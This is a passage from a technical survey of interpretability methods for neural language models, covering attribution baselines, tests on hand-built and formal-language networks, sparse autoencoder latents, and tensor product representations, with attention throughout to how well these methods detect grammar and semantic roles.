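Most of these methods need a baseline input. A common choice is a vector of zeros, but networks never receive such a vector in training, so the output may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word. Researchers can instead use a padding symbol, replace each symbol according to a fixed rule, or draw replacements from the corpus, with or without requiring them to fit the rest of the string. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because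 users normally have no ground truth to help them choose a baseline.

### Four networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so their computations were fully known. The networks solve three tasks:

- **Counting.** Does the string contain more "a"s than "b"s? A single memory cell goes up for each "a" and down for each "b". The two letters should get scores of similar size and opposite sign.
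- **Subsequences.** Does the string contain "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between? One network uses seven counters. Another imitates a finite-state automaton, which remembers only its current state and the last letter. Only letters that belong to one of the four subsequences should get a score.
- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket must come next? The network keeps a stack of open brackets, and the last open one should get the highest score.

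Hao applied occlusion, saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. Only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched Hao's expectations, and only on the counting task.

The known weights make it possible to explain many of the failures. On the counting task, saliency is always zero because the network's gradients for "a" and "b" are equal and opposite, and the method adds them up. On the bracket task, the network's units are so close to their limits that all three gradient-based methods return only zeros. LRP found the matching bracket on this task, but it often also gave smaller scores to other open brackets.

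Occlusion failed on the automaton because its baseline, a vector of zeros, resets this network to its starting state. In "acb", the "c" is irrelevant, since "a" and "b" already form a subsequence. But when occlusion replaces "c" with zeros, the network loses its record of the "a" and processes only the "b". Its output changes, so occlusion marks "c" as relevant.

For the subsequence task, Hao also ran a numerical test. It repeatedly deletes the letter with the highest score until none of the four subsequences is left, and records how much of the string it had to delete. Lower is better:

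| Method | Network with counters | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Deleting at random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The two networks give the same answer to every string, yet integrated gradients scores close to the best possible result on one and no better than chance on the other. Testing the method only on the first network would not have revealed its failure on the second. Researchers don't know which kind of computation a trained network performs.

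The extreme weights cause part of the problem. LRP gives zeros to stretches of text with as many "a"s as "b"s, because the counter returns almost exactly to zero. When Hao made the weights less extreme, the share of test strings with these zeros fell from 99.8% at the most extreme setting to 22% at a milder one where the network was still always right, and to 0.2% at one where its accuracy had dropped to 90%. Trained networks are seldom so exact, so this failure may be less common in practice.

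Some of the "failures" also depend on what we expect a score to mean. In "aacb", occlusion gives both "a"s a score of zero on the network with counters. Hao counts them as relevant, but removing either one has no effect.

### Markers planted in real text

Testing attribution methods on networks trained on realistic text requires a different kind of ground truth. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial marker words into film reviews and online comments, and labelled these examples by a rule about the markers. They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the original data plus the altered examples. They confirmed that these networks scored nearly 100% on new examples labelled by the rule, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%. They therefore expected a good attribution method to rank the markers at the top.

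In the simplest rule, one marker determines the label. In another, the order of two markers determines it, so the same words can appear with either label, as in a reversible sentence. For BERT, measuring the size of the gradient found 87–100% of the markers across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it found only about half when the rule involved two markers.

The best baseline for integrated gradients depended on the dataset. With BERT and a single marker, integrated gradients found the marker in 79% of short film reviews but only 28% of long ones when the baseline was a padding symbol. With a mask symbol, which BERT uses for hidden words, the figures were 71% and 99%, and with zeros they were 29% and 59%.

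### Finding which brackets belong together

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on their perfectly accurate networks, which were LSTMs with one layer and 20 hidden units. They report similar results for transformers. To score a method, they rank its interaction scores for each symbol and check where the correct partner comes:

Average Relative Rank = average of (rank of the correct partner) / (N − 1)

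N is the number of symbols. The lowest score in a row has rank 0 and the highest has rank N − 1, so each row must include the symbol's own entry. Suppose that a method returns the following made-up scores for "([])", with each symbol's own entry set to 0:

| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ) | Partner's rank | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| [ | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
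| ] | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| ) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The average is 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for random scores. But the method ranked the correct partner first for only one of the four brackets, mainly because it gives neighbors higher scores.

On the identity rule, where only the first two symbols matter, scores with a zero baseline ranged from 0.30 for Archipelago to 0.83 for the Shapley–Taylor index. The Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93. When Jumelet and Zuidema drew baselines from other well-formed strings, group ablation, Integrated Hessians and both Shapley indices scored 1.00, but Archipelago fell to 0.24. With baselines from corrupted strings, Archipelago scored 1.00 and Integrated Hessians 0.31. Only the two Shapley indices scored 1.00 with both types of baseline.

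The next table shows the results on Dyck-2, the language of nested round and square brackets, with five of the baselines:

| Method | Zeros | Swapped bracket type | Well-formed strings | Drawn regardless of the rest | Drawn to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
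| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |

The Hessian, which had done well on the identity rule, scored 0.413, which is below chance.

Swapping works because this baseline replaces round brackets with square ones and vice versa, but never changes an opening bracket into a closing one. Each bracket therefore keeps its partner, and if one is swapped, the string stays well-formed only if its partner is swapped too. In "([])", swapping the inner pair gives "(())", which is well-formed, while swapping the first two brackets gives "[(])", which is malformed. If the network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, the pairwise formula with all other brackets present gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair.

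The published formula for group ablation would give partners the smallest score, because swapping both does no harm. The method's score of 1.000 makes sense only if the ranking put the smallest drop at the top.

We can also conclude from the perfect score that the network does more than count brackets. A network that only counted them could also reach 100% accuracy, but it would accept "[(])" as readily as "(())", so wrong pairs would tie with right ones and group ablation could not score 1.000. This conclusion doesn't depend on any further trust in the method, because the scores here are just the network's answers to altered strings.

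However, swapping works so well because Jumelet and Zuidema designed it with the answer in mind, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what its English equivalent would be. Drawing replacements that fit the rest of the string is more general and did almost as well with the Shapley indices. But to do this, they relied on being able to generate every string of the language up to a certain length, which nobody can do for English.

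Jumelet and Zuidema found a similar pattern with palindromes, where each symbol in the first half has a partner in the second. Group ablation and both Shapley indices scored below 0.5 with a baseline of zeros, but at least 0.999 when the replacements came from well-formed strings. The paper concludes that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail". This is true of brackets and palindromes but not of the identity rule, where each method reached 1.00 with one of the baselines.

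### The same methods on English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English. They used sentences of at most 14 words so that they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly, and left out sentences with words that RoBERTa splits into pieces.

As the answer key, they used a dependency tree, in which every word except the main one depends on another word, its parent. A program called spaCy produced the trees, and the score shows how highly a method ranked each word's interaction with its parent. Three of the baselines appear in both experiments, and the table compares two of them:

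| Method | Zeros: brackets | Zeros: English | Drawn from the corpus: brackets | Drawn from the corpus: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.746 | 0.923 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.741 | 0.952 | 0.658 |

All three methods do much better on brackets with replacements from the corpus than with zeros, but on English they do better with zeros. The third shared baseline, which draws each replacement separately according to how common it is, shows the same reversal. The highest score, 0.757, came from group ablation with a padding symbol. A baseline chosen by testing on brackets would have been the wrong one for RoBERTa, and with group ablation it would have given a result no better than chance.

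Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem, the question of how to carry a guarantee of faithfulness from a small, controlled task over to a large model and natural language. They don't claim to have shown that the bracket results are useless. The methods may work differently on RoBERTa, or they may work just as well but RoBERTa may rely less on dependency structure than expected.

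The experiment can't separate these explanations because it assumes that the dependency tree is the correct answer. The tree is one way of analyzing the sentence, and RoBERTa need not use it when judging acceptability. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that they assume a word should interact strongly with its parent, and that other interactions probably matter too. The scores also correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgment of whether the sentence was acceptable.

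Even the scores above chance may partly reflect word distance. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", three of the six words that have a parent are next to it, so a method that favored neighboring words would score above 0.5 without detecting any grammar. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that interactions in BERT and GPT-2 become steadily weaker as words get farther apart. When they compared only pairs at the same distance, words that were closer in the dependency tree still tended to interact more strongly, especially in BERT. Interactions therefore do seem to be linked to syntax, but a plain Average Relative Rank doesn't separate that link from the effect of distance.

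An answer key can also contain ordinary mistakes. Arras and colleagues studied whether attribution methods identify the subject when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They found that an earlier benchmark had always taken the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised the score of one method, ALTI-Logit, on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means that the method always ranked the subject first.

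### Tests that come closer to semantic roles

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares attribution scores for input words with semantic role labels. Arras and colleagues come fairly close, with about 29,000 natural sentences in which the answer key is the subject of a particular verb. The best method depended on the family of models. This table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring word pieces:

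| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP both divide the output among the input words. ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as fixed, whereas AttnLRP also traces where they come from. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking changes between families.

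But the subject of a sentence is not always its agent. In "The lawyer was helped by the doctor", a model chooses "was" over "were" because of "lawyer", the theme. A method that finds "lawyer" passes an agreement test, but this doesn't show whether it could find the agent, "doctor". The same limitation applies to *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020), which uses LRP to show that LSTMs do better on agreement when they distinguish subjects from other nouns.

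Other recent tests build the answer key without using grammar. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, joins two unrelated passages and checks whether the attribution scores fall on the evidence in the second one.

In their study of semantic role circuits, Aljaafari and colleagues did use role labels, but they scored a model's internal connections rather than its input words. Their templates produce pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the words that signal a role. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a goal such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument such as "truck". They score a connection by multiplying the difference in a component's output between the two sentences by an average gradient. Using the second sentence as the baseline input is a good solution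 because the model receives ordinary words instead of zeros.

However, nobody knows which connections should carry a role, so the main check was whether the model still completed the sentences correctly when only the selected connections were active. The results of this check fluctuated considerably during training. The finding that 20 components hold around 90% of the attribution is less striking because Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the 200 highest-scoring connections. These involved fewer than 40 components, so the top 20 were about half of those left. The eight roles they studied did not include agent or theme. Because the word lists pair each role with typical fillers, a model could often succeed by learning that a tool tends to follow "with the".

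Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, asked three language models questions such as "Who treated someone?" about actives, passives, relative clauses and other structures. One of their methods used gradients, as saliency does, though none of them scored input words. It took the gradient of the difference between the two possible answers' scores with respect to an internal vector, and averaged it over many sentences to get a direction. Pushing the internal vectors in the directions they found could change whom a model named, but it didn't change how the models linked people to roles any more than control pushes of the same strength did. A gradient may therefore show what would change an answer about roles without showing how the model worked out the roles.

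### Scoring "Who helped?"

Suppose we built the missing test from the toy grammar of doctors, lawyers and students. A network reads "The lawyer was helped by the doctor" and has to answer the question "Who helped?" We count its output as 1 if it answers "doctor" and 0 if it answers "lawyer". Because "was" and "by" always occur together in this corpus, at least three networks would answer every question correctly. If we allow only "was" and "by" to be removed, and assume that each network reads the sentence as active when it finds no sign of a passive, their scores are as follows:

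| The network recognizes a passive by | Occlusion: "was", "by" | Shapley: "was", "by" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by" alone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| either word | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| both words together | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

Every number in the table is right for its network. But if the answer key requires high scores for both "was" and "by", occlusion passes only on the third network. If it requires a positive interaction between them, even a flawless interaction method fails on the first two. The grammar doesn't determine which row to expect, or the right answer when one of the words is missing, because "The lawyer helped by the doctor" isn't a sentence in the corpus. Removing both words gives a valid sentence with the roles reversed, much like swapping a pair of brackets, but this can't separate the contributions of the two words.

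Scoring pairs with Average Relative Rank makes the choice of key even more important. Leave out both instances of "the", and suppose that a method gives "doctor" the following interaction scores: 4 with "by", 3 with "lawyer", 2 with "helped", 1 with "was" and 0 for its own entry. There are at least three reasonable candidates for the correct partner:

| Answer key | Partner of "doctor" | Relative rank |
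|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree: "doctor" depends on "by" | by | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Choice between the two possible answers | lawyer | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Semantic role: "doctor" is the agent of "helped" | helped | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The same output would count as perfect under one answer key and mediocre under another. The key based on roles seems the most natural for this corpus, but it may be the least fair. Each sentence has only one verb, so a network can identify the helper without using the word "helped", and a faithful attribution method would then give the pair of helper and verb a low score.

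A richer corpus would make the key easier to defend. To answer a question about "The doctor that the lawyer helped followed the student", a network has to match the verb in the question with the right verb in the sentence. "The lawyer was helping the doctor" contains "was" without "by", and "The lawyer helped the doctor by the door" contains "by" without "was". A network that relies only on the presence of both words will get "The lawyer was helping the doctor by the door" wrong, so adding that sentence gives us a reason to expect a score for the verb's ending.

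## Can methods that use no labels find the grammar's categories?

A probe can find only the categories researchers train it to predict, so a probe for agents won't reveal a grouping of words that nobody has thought of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to avoid this limitation, because SAEs learn from the network's internal vectors alone. Training an SAE produces hundreds or thousands of unnamed latents. Researchers can use a generated corpus to check whether any of them match the grammar's categories.

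In published experiments, some latents match parts of speech or track how deeply a sequence is nested. Almost none of these experiments test for agents and themes.

### Matching latents to categories

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, but researchers need labels afterward to decide which latent stands for which category. They run labeled sentences through the network, record where each latent is active, and pick the latent that best fits each category. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find latents for concepts such as animals and countries in large language models.

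One measure of fit is the correlation between a latent's activity and the label. Another is F1, which combines precision (the share of words activating the latent that belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category's words that activate the latent):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose we look for an agent latent in a network that reads the toy grammar of doctors, lawyers and students, and we count only the nouns. Four possible latents would score as follows:

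| The latent is active on | F1, 50% active sentences | Correlation, 50% active | F1, 90% active sentences | Correlation, 90% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every noun | 0.67 | undefined | 0.67 | undefined |
| the first noun | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| the noun after "by" | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A latent for the first noun looks like an excellent agent latent in the unbalanced corpus, but its correlation with agents is zero in the balanced one. The table also shows that an F1 of 0.67 means little here, since a latent that is active on every noun reaches that score without distinguishing among them.

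Picking the best of many latents can also turn up a match by chance. With 100 test nouns, the correlation between a label and an unrelated latent typically differs from zero by about 0.1, so the best of 1,024 unrelated latents would reach roughly 0.3. Researchers can guard against this by testing the chosen latent on new sentences.

### Brackets, arithmetic and parts of speech

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three languages, each generated by a PCFG. The first was Dyck-2, the bracket language that Jumelet and Zuidema had used. The second consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front. The third was a small fragment of English with these rules:

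- Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
- NounPhrase → pronoun, noun, adjective noun, or NounPhrase conjunction NounPhrase
- VerbPhrase → verb, verb NounPhrase, VerbPhrase adverb, or VerbPhrase conjunction VerbPhrase

Each part of speech had ten words. The transformers had two blocks and vectors of 128 numbers. Over 99% of the strings they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block. To keep most latents inactive, they used either an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' values to the training loss, or a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

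To find out what the latents stood for, the researchers first worked out what a program would need to track to generate each language. For arithmetic, it could use a counter for the number of expressions still missing. The counter starts at 1. An operator with n operands raises it by n − 1, and a digit lowers it by 1. After a two-operand operator, a digit and a one-operand operator, the counter has gone from 1 to 2, back to 1, and stayed there, so one more expression will complete the string. For brackets, the program would need to track the depth (the number of brackets still open), and for English, the part of speech.

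They then inspected the latents by hand and correlated their activity with these explanations:

| Language | The latent is active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | when exactly one more expression is needed | 0.972 |
| Arithmetic | on the last symbol | 0.984 |
| Brackets | at depth 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Brackets | when no bracket of the first type is open | 0.925 |
| Brackets | when no bracket of the second type is open | 0.814 |
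| English | on adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | on adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | on verbs | 0.964 |
| English | on conjunctions | 0.932 |

These correlations are far too high to be luck. The arithmetic result is the most interesting, because the same digit can leave one expression missing in one string and five in another, so the latent can't just recognize particular symbols. The network probably computes something like a counter, since finding the same positions without one would take a much more complicated procedure.

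The English latents are weaker evidence of grammar. Every word in this language belongs to a single part of speech, so a latent can match "adjective" perfectly by responding to a fixed list of ten words. This still suggests that the network treats the ten adjectives alike, but the latent doesn't need information about the rest of the sentence. An agent latent would need it, because the same noun can be an agent in one sentence and a theme in another.

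Menon and colleagues write that they found latents for each part of speech, but their list of correlations has no entry for nouns or pronouns, the two parts of speech that can name the participants in an event. The SAEs that produced the English latents also allowed up to 128 active latents for a vector of 128 numbers, so they could reconstruct the vectors well without having to find a compact description.

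Latents for parts of speech also occur in models trained on ordinary text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found them among latents that are active on a large share of words. Other researchers had suspected that such latents were a side effect of training.

### How much depends on the settings

An SAE is useful only if its reconstructions preserve what the network needs. Menon and colleagues tested this by replacing the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction, letting the network generate strings, and counting how many were valid. They did this with four kinds of normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard length. One of the four also included a pre-bias, a learned vector that is added to the input and subtracted again at the end. The table gives the percentage of valid strings, averaged over SAEs of different sizes and with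 different limits on activity:

| Normalization | L1: brackets | L1: arithmetic | L1: English | Top-k: brackets | Top-k: arithmetic | Top-k: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 33.31 | 0.29 | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| Inputs | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Inputs and decoder, with pre-bias | 0.00 | 6.50 | 1.13 | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

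For English, the average for top-k SAEs fell from 92.46% to 0.37% when the researchers normalized both inputs and reconstructions. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty did badly almost everywhere, and their latents were harder to interpret. However, the latent for the last arithmetic symbol came from one of these SAEs.

The top-k columns show a pattern, although Menon and colleagues see no clear trend in these numbers. In all three languages, the first two rows do best, the version with a pre-bias does worse, and normalizing the reconstructions ruins the result. One likely reason is that normalizing gives every reconstructed vector the same length, while the second block may rely on differences in length.

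Researchers working with natural text could notice such a failure by measuring how much worse a language model predicts words when it receives the reconstructions. But they can't assume that a good reconstruction contains the right categories, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with artificial vectors that an SAE can reconstruct well without learning the true features.

### Changing a latent without changing the output

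A latent that correlates with adjectives may have no influence on what the network does. To test for an influence, Menon and colleagues clamped latents, which means setting a latent to a fixed value at every word while the network generates text:

1. They recorded the latent's largest absolute value, v, in 1,280 sequences.
2. They chose eleven evenly spaced values from −v to v.
3. For each word, they encoded the first block's output with the SAE, replaced the latent's value with the chosen one, and left the other latents alone.
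4. They decoded the result and passed it to the second block, which predicted the next word.

In this grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, so if the second block used the adjective latent, a high value should have made nouns more common. But the mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed at any of the eleven values. Latents for other parts of speech had no clear effect either.

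The arithmetic network gave the same result. Menon and colleagues gave it unfinished strings that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. They clamped the latent that was normally active when exactly one expression was missing, setting it to −v, 0 or v. The network completed each string with the right number of expressions at all three values.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the network uses the adjective latent to predict what comes next. The network must still track parts of speech in some way to write grammatical sentences. That information could be spread over several latents, so that the others still determine the output when one is clamped. The second block could also respond to the particular word, since ten separate rules of the form "after this adjective, write a noun" would work as well as one rule for all adjectives. Clamping all the latents that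 correlate with a category at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Training latents to have effects

Menon and colleagues then tried to build influence into the training. They added a term to the loss that compares two words from the same sequence, choosing for each word the one with the most similar latents. Call the two sets of latents l₁ and l₂, and let g be the rest of the computation, from the latents to the network's predictions. For a random number m between 0 and 1, the added term is the squared distance between

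g(m·l₁ + (1 − m)·l₂) and m·g(l₁) + (1 − m)·g(l₂).

Moving the latents halfway from one word to the other should therefore move the predictions about halfway too. With this term, clamping an adjective latent made nouns more common, as the grammar predicts. Clamping verb and adverb latents also had the expected effects. But once the mix of words had shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply.

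The new training found interpretable latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but none for the other parts of speech and none in the bracket and arithmetic networks. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the added term, which rewards g for being linear. In a transformer, attention is highly nonlinear, while the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, is closer to linear. The training therefore favors latents that act through the feed-forward part, and these work well for adjectives, verbs and adverbs because what can follow them in this grammar doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, so the network needs attention to predict it.

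Their measurements support only part of this explanation. They clamped an adjective latent, limited which parts of the model the change could affect, and compared the predictions with those of a normal run and a fully clamped run. When the change affected only the output of the feed-forward part, the predictions were almost the same as in the clamped run (a divergence of 0.0065). When it affected only the output of attention, they were almost the same as in the normal run (0.00009). But changing only what the feed-forward part receives from attention also nearly reproduced the clamped run (0.04), while changing only what it receives directly had almost no effect. They predict the opposite, so unless two labels in their results are swapped, the change reaches the feed-forward part through attention.

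If the explanation is right, this training would be a poor choice for finding semantic roles, because it discourages the latents that would distinguish a sentence's nouns by their relation to the verb.

### The shape of a category

Some SAEs can't isolate certain categories even when the network represents them clearly. For example, a network might represent three parts of speech as the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A latent in a standard SAE is active on one side of a threshold, so it can isolate the words at 1 or at 3, but if it is active at 2, it is also active at 1 or 3. If the three groups are equally large, no such latent can have an F1 above 0.67 for the middle group.

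In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each type of SAE assumes about how categories are arranged. Standard SAEs and a variant called JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary separates each category from all the others. Top-k SAEs assume that categories lie in different directions from the origin. Because k is the same for every input, they also assume that each category takes up the same number of dimensions.

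The first tests used artificial points. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster, standard and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, F1 never exceeded 0.5. In another test, the clusters took up 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

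They also designed an SAE called SpaDE that assumes neither flat boundaries nor equal dimensions. Each of its latents has a reference point wᵢ, and the latents depend on the distance between the network's vector x and these points:

z = sparsemax(−s‖x − wᵢ‖²)

The number s controls how quickly a latent's score falls with distance. Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and usually sets many of them to zero. In our example with three groups, suppose the reference points are 1, 2 and 3, and s = 1. For a word at 2, the scores are −1, 0 and −1, and sparsemax turns them into 0, 1 and 0. The second latent isolates the middle group, which a threshold could not do.

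Hindupur and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on Menon and colleagues' English grammar and compared the four types of SAE. The parts of speech formed visible clusters in the network's vectors that took up different numbers of dimensions. As predicted, top-k SAEs needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different settings for different parts of speech.

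Two SAEs trained on the same network can therefore lead researchers to different conclusions about its categories. If a standard SAE has no latent for nouns, the reason may be that the nouns lie between other groups of words. This result doesn't show that SpaDE is the best choice in general, and its designers don't claim that. SpaDE assumes that distance separates the categories, which suits a grammar where each word has a single part of speech. Its designers also warn that it can split a category into many small special cases.

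Parts of speech also exclude one another, and Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive categories. A noun can have more than one semantic role, however. In "The student that the professor helped followed the lawyer", the student is the theme of "helped" and the agent of "followed". We would expect a good agent latent and a good theme latent to both be active on that noun, so separate clusters would be the wrong thing to look for.

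### Comparing similarities with syntax trees

Researchers can also compare a network with a grammar without looking for individual components. Chrupała and Alishahi's method measures the similarity of each pair of sentences twice, once by their vectors in the network and once by their syntax trees, and correlates the two sets of scores. Two trees count as similar if they share many fragments, and a setting determines how much weight large shared fragments get.

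In a more flexible version, Chrupała and Alishahi compare each sentence with 200 reference sentences, measuring how similar their trees are and how similar their vectors are. They then fit a linear model that predicts the tree similarities from the vector similarities. This is closer to a probe, because the model can pick out the part of the vectors related to the trees.

Their three arithmetic networks and one with random weights scored as follows:

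| Network | Direct correlation | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Calculates the value | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Predicts the depth of the tree | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Rewrites with operators in front | 0.53 | 0.96 |

(These are the scores with less weight on large fragments.)

The network that rewrites expressions has to keep the whole tree, and it scores highest on both measures. In the flexible version, the network that calculates values scores slightly below the random network, so its score of 0.61 is not evidence that it represents the tree.

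The direct correlation also needs to be compared with a random network's score, but for a different reason. It is −0.33 before training, so even a score near zero after training is a large change. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the random network's score, which gives the value network 0.34. They advise against subtracting it in the flexible version, because a random and a trained network may allow equally good predictions for different reasons.

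They then compared BERT and InferSent with the trees of 2,002 English sentences from the web, after removing the words from the trees. With full weight on large fragments, the direct correlation was 0.18 for BERT's best layer and 0.10 for InferSent. It was about zero or slightly negative for untrained versions of both models and for simple word counts. The trained models therefore capture some syntax, most of all in BERT's upper-middle layers.

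This test can't detect semantic roles. With the words removed, "The doctor followed the student" and "The student followed the doctor" have identical trees, so the method treats them as perfectly similar even though the roles are reversed. An active sentence and its passive version have the same roles but different trees. Chrupała and Alishahi mention Abstract Meaning Representation as another structure to compare with. For generated sentences, researchers could use the event descriptions directly.

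### "Roles" that are positions

Some researchers report finding roles in a network, but they don't mean semantic roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) call any position in a structure a role, such as "third word" or "last word before 'after'", and call the word in that position its filler. In "The student was followed by the doctor", "student" fills the role of first noun, whatever part the student plays in the event. We call these roles slots to distinguish them from semantic roles.

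A sum of word vectors can't record who is in which slot. If "doctor" is 1 and "student" is 2, both orders add up to 3. A tensor product representation solves this by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the slot's vector before adding up the results. With (1, 0) for the first slot and (0, 1) for the second, "doctor, student" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), and "student, doctor" becomes (2, 1). Soulos and colleagues test whether a linear transformation of such a sum can imitate a network's vectors:

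vector ≈ W Σᵢ (fillerᵢ ⊗ slotᵢ) + b

Earlier work required researchers to specify the slots. Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to assign each word to one of 50 slots without being told what the slots should be. They applied it to SCAN, an artificial language in which a command such as "jump opposite left" translates to the actions "turn left, turn left, jump". The network they analyzed encoded each command as one vector and got 98.47% of new commands right.

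They tested the imitation by giving it to the part of the network that writes the actions and counting correct outputs. With learned slots, 94.83% were correct. When they allowed only one slot per word and refitted the formula, 92.44% were still correct. The slots they had designed by hand did much worse: counting from the left gave 6.68%, counting from both ends gave 10.72%, and defining a slot by the neighboring words gave 44.00%. Someone who had tried only these would have concluded that the network's vectors don't have this kind of structure.

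The learned slots were interpretable. Slot 30 was reserved for "and", slot 17 appeared only in commands with "after", and slots 8 and 46 held the last word before and after it. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules like these, which predicted every slot correctly in 98.7% of the test commands. They also edited the vectors, for instance by subtracting "opposite" in its slot and adding "around". The network usually produced the actions for the edited command, even after several replacements in a row, so it uses the structure they found.

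For natural sentences, they found nothing comparable. They tried to imitate the vectors of four sentence models and compared the error with that of a version in which every word has the same slot, so that order is lost:

| Model | Error with learned slots, compared with no slots |
|---|---|
| Skip-Thought | 5% higher |
| InferSent | 7% lower |
| SPINN | 21% lower |
| Stanford Sentiment Model | 41% lower |

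Soulos and colleagues conclude that these vectors show little evidence of structure. For InferSent, this agrees with Ettinger and colleagues, who could not read the agent from its vectors. The last two reductions are not trivial, but without a decoder to test the imitations on, we can't tell whether the remaining error matters. All four models are also much older than today's language models.

### Closer to agents and themes

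Two papers from August 2026 apply the same idea to recent language models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) analyzed the vectors that seven models compute for the period at the end of a sentence. They trained a decoder to reproduce the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder imitation vectors made from fillers and slots. This time they specified the slots themselves, so the method used labels.

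For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder got every sentence right using only the slots subject, verb and object. For more varied sentences, including passives, slots based on grammatical position did clearly worse than slots that count words from both ends. McCoy and colleagues infer that these vectors mainly capture word order. But the decoder has to reproduce the sentence word for word, which requires knowing the word order but not who did what. A decoder that had to name the agent might have favored different slots.

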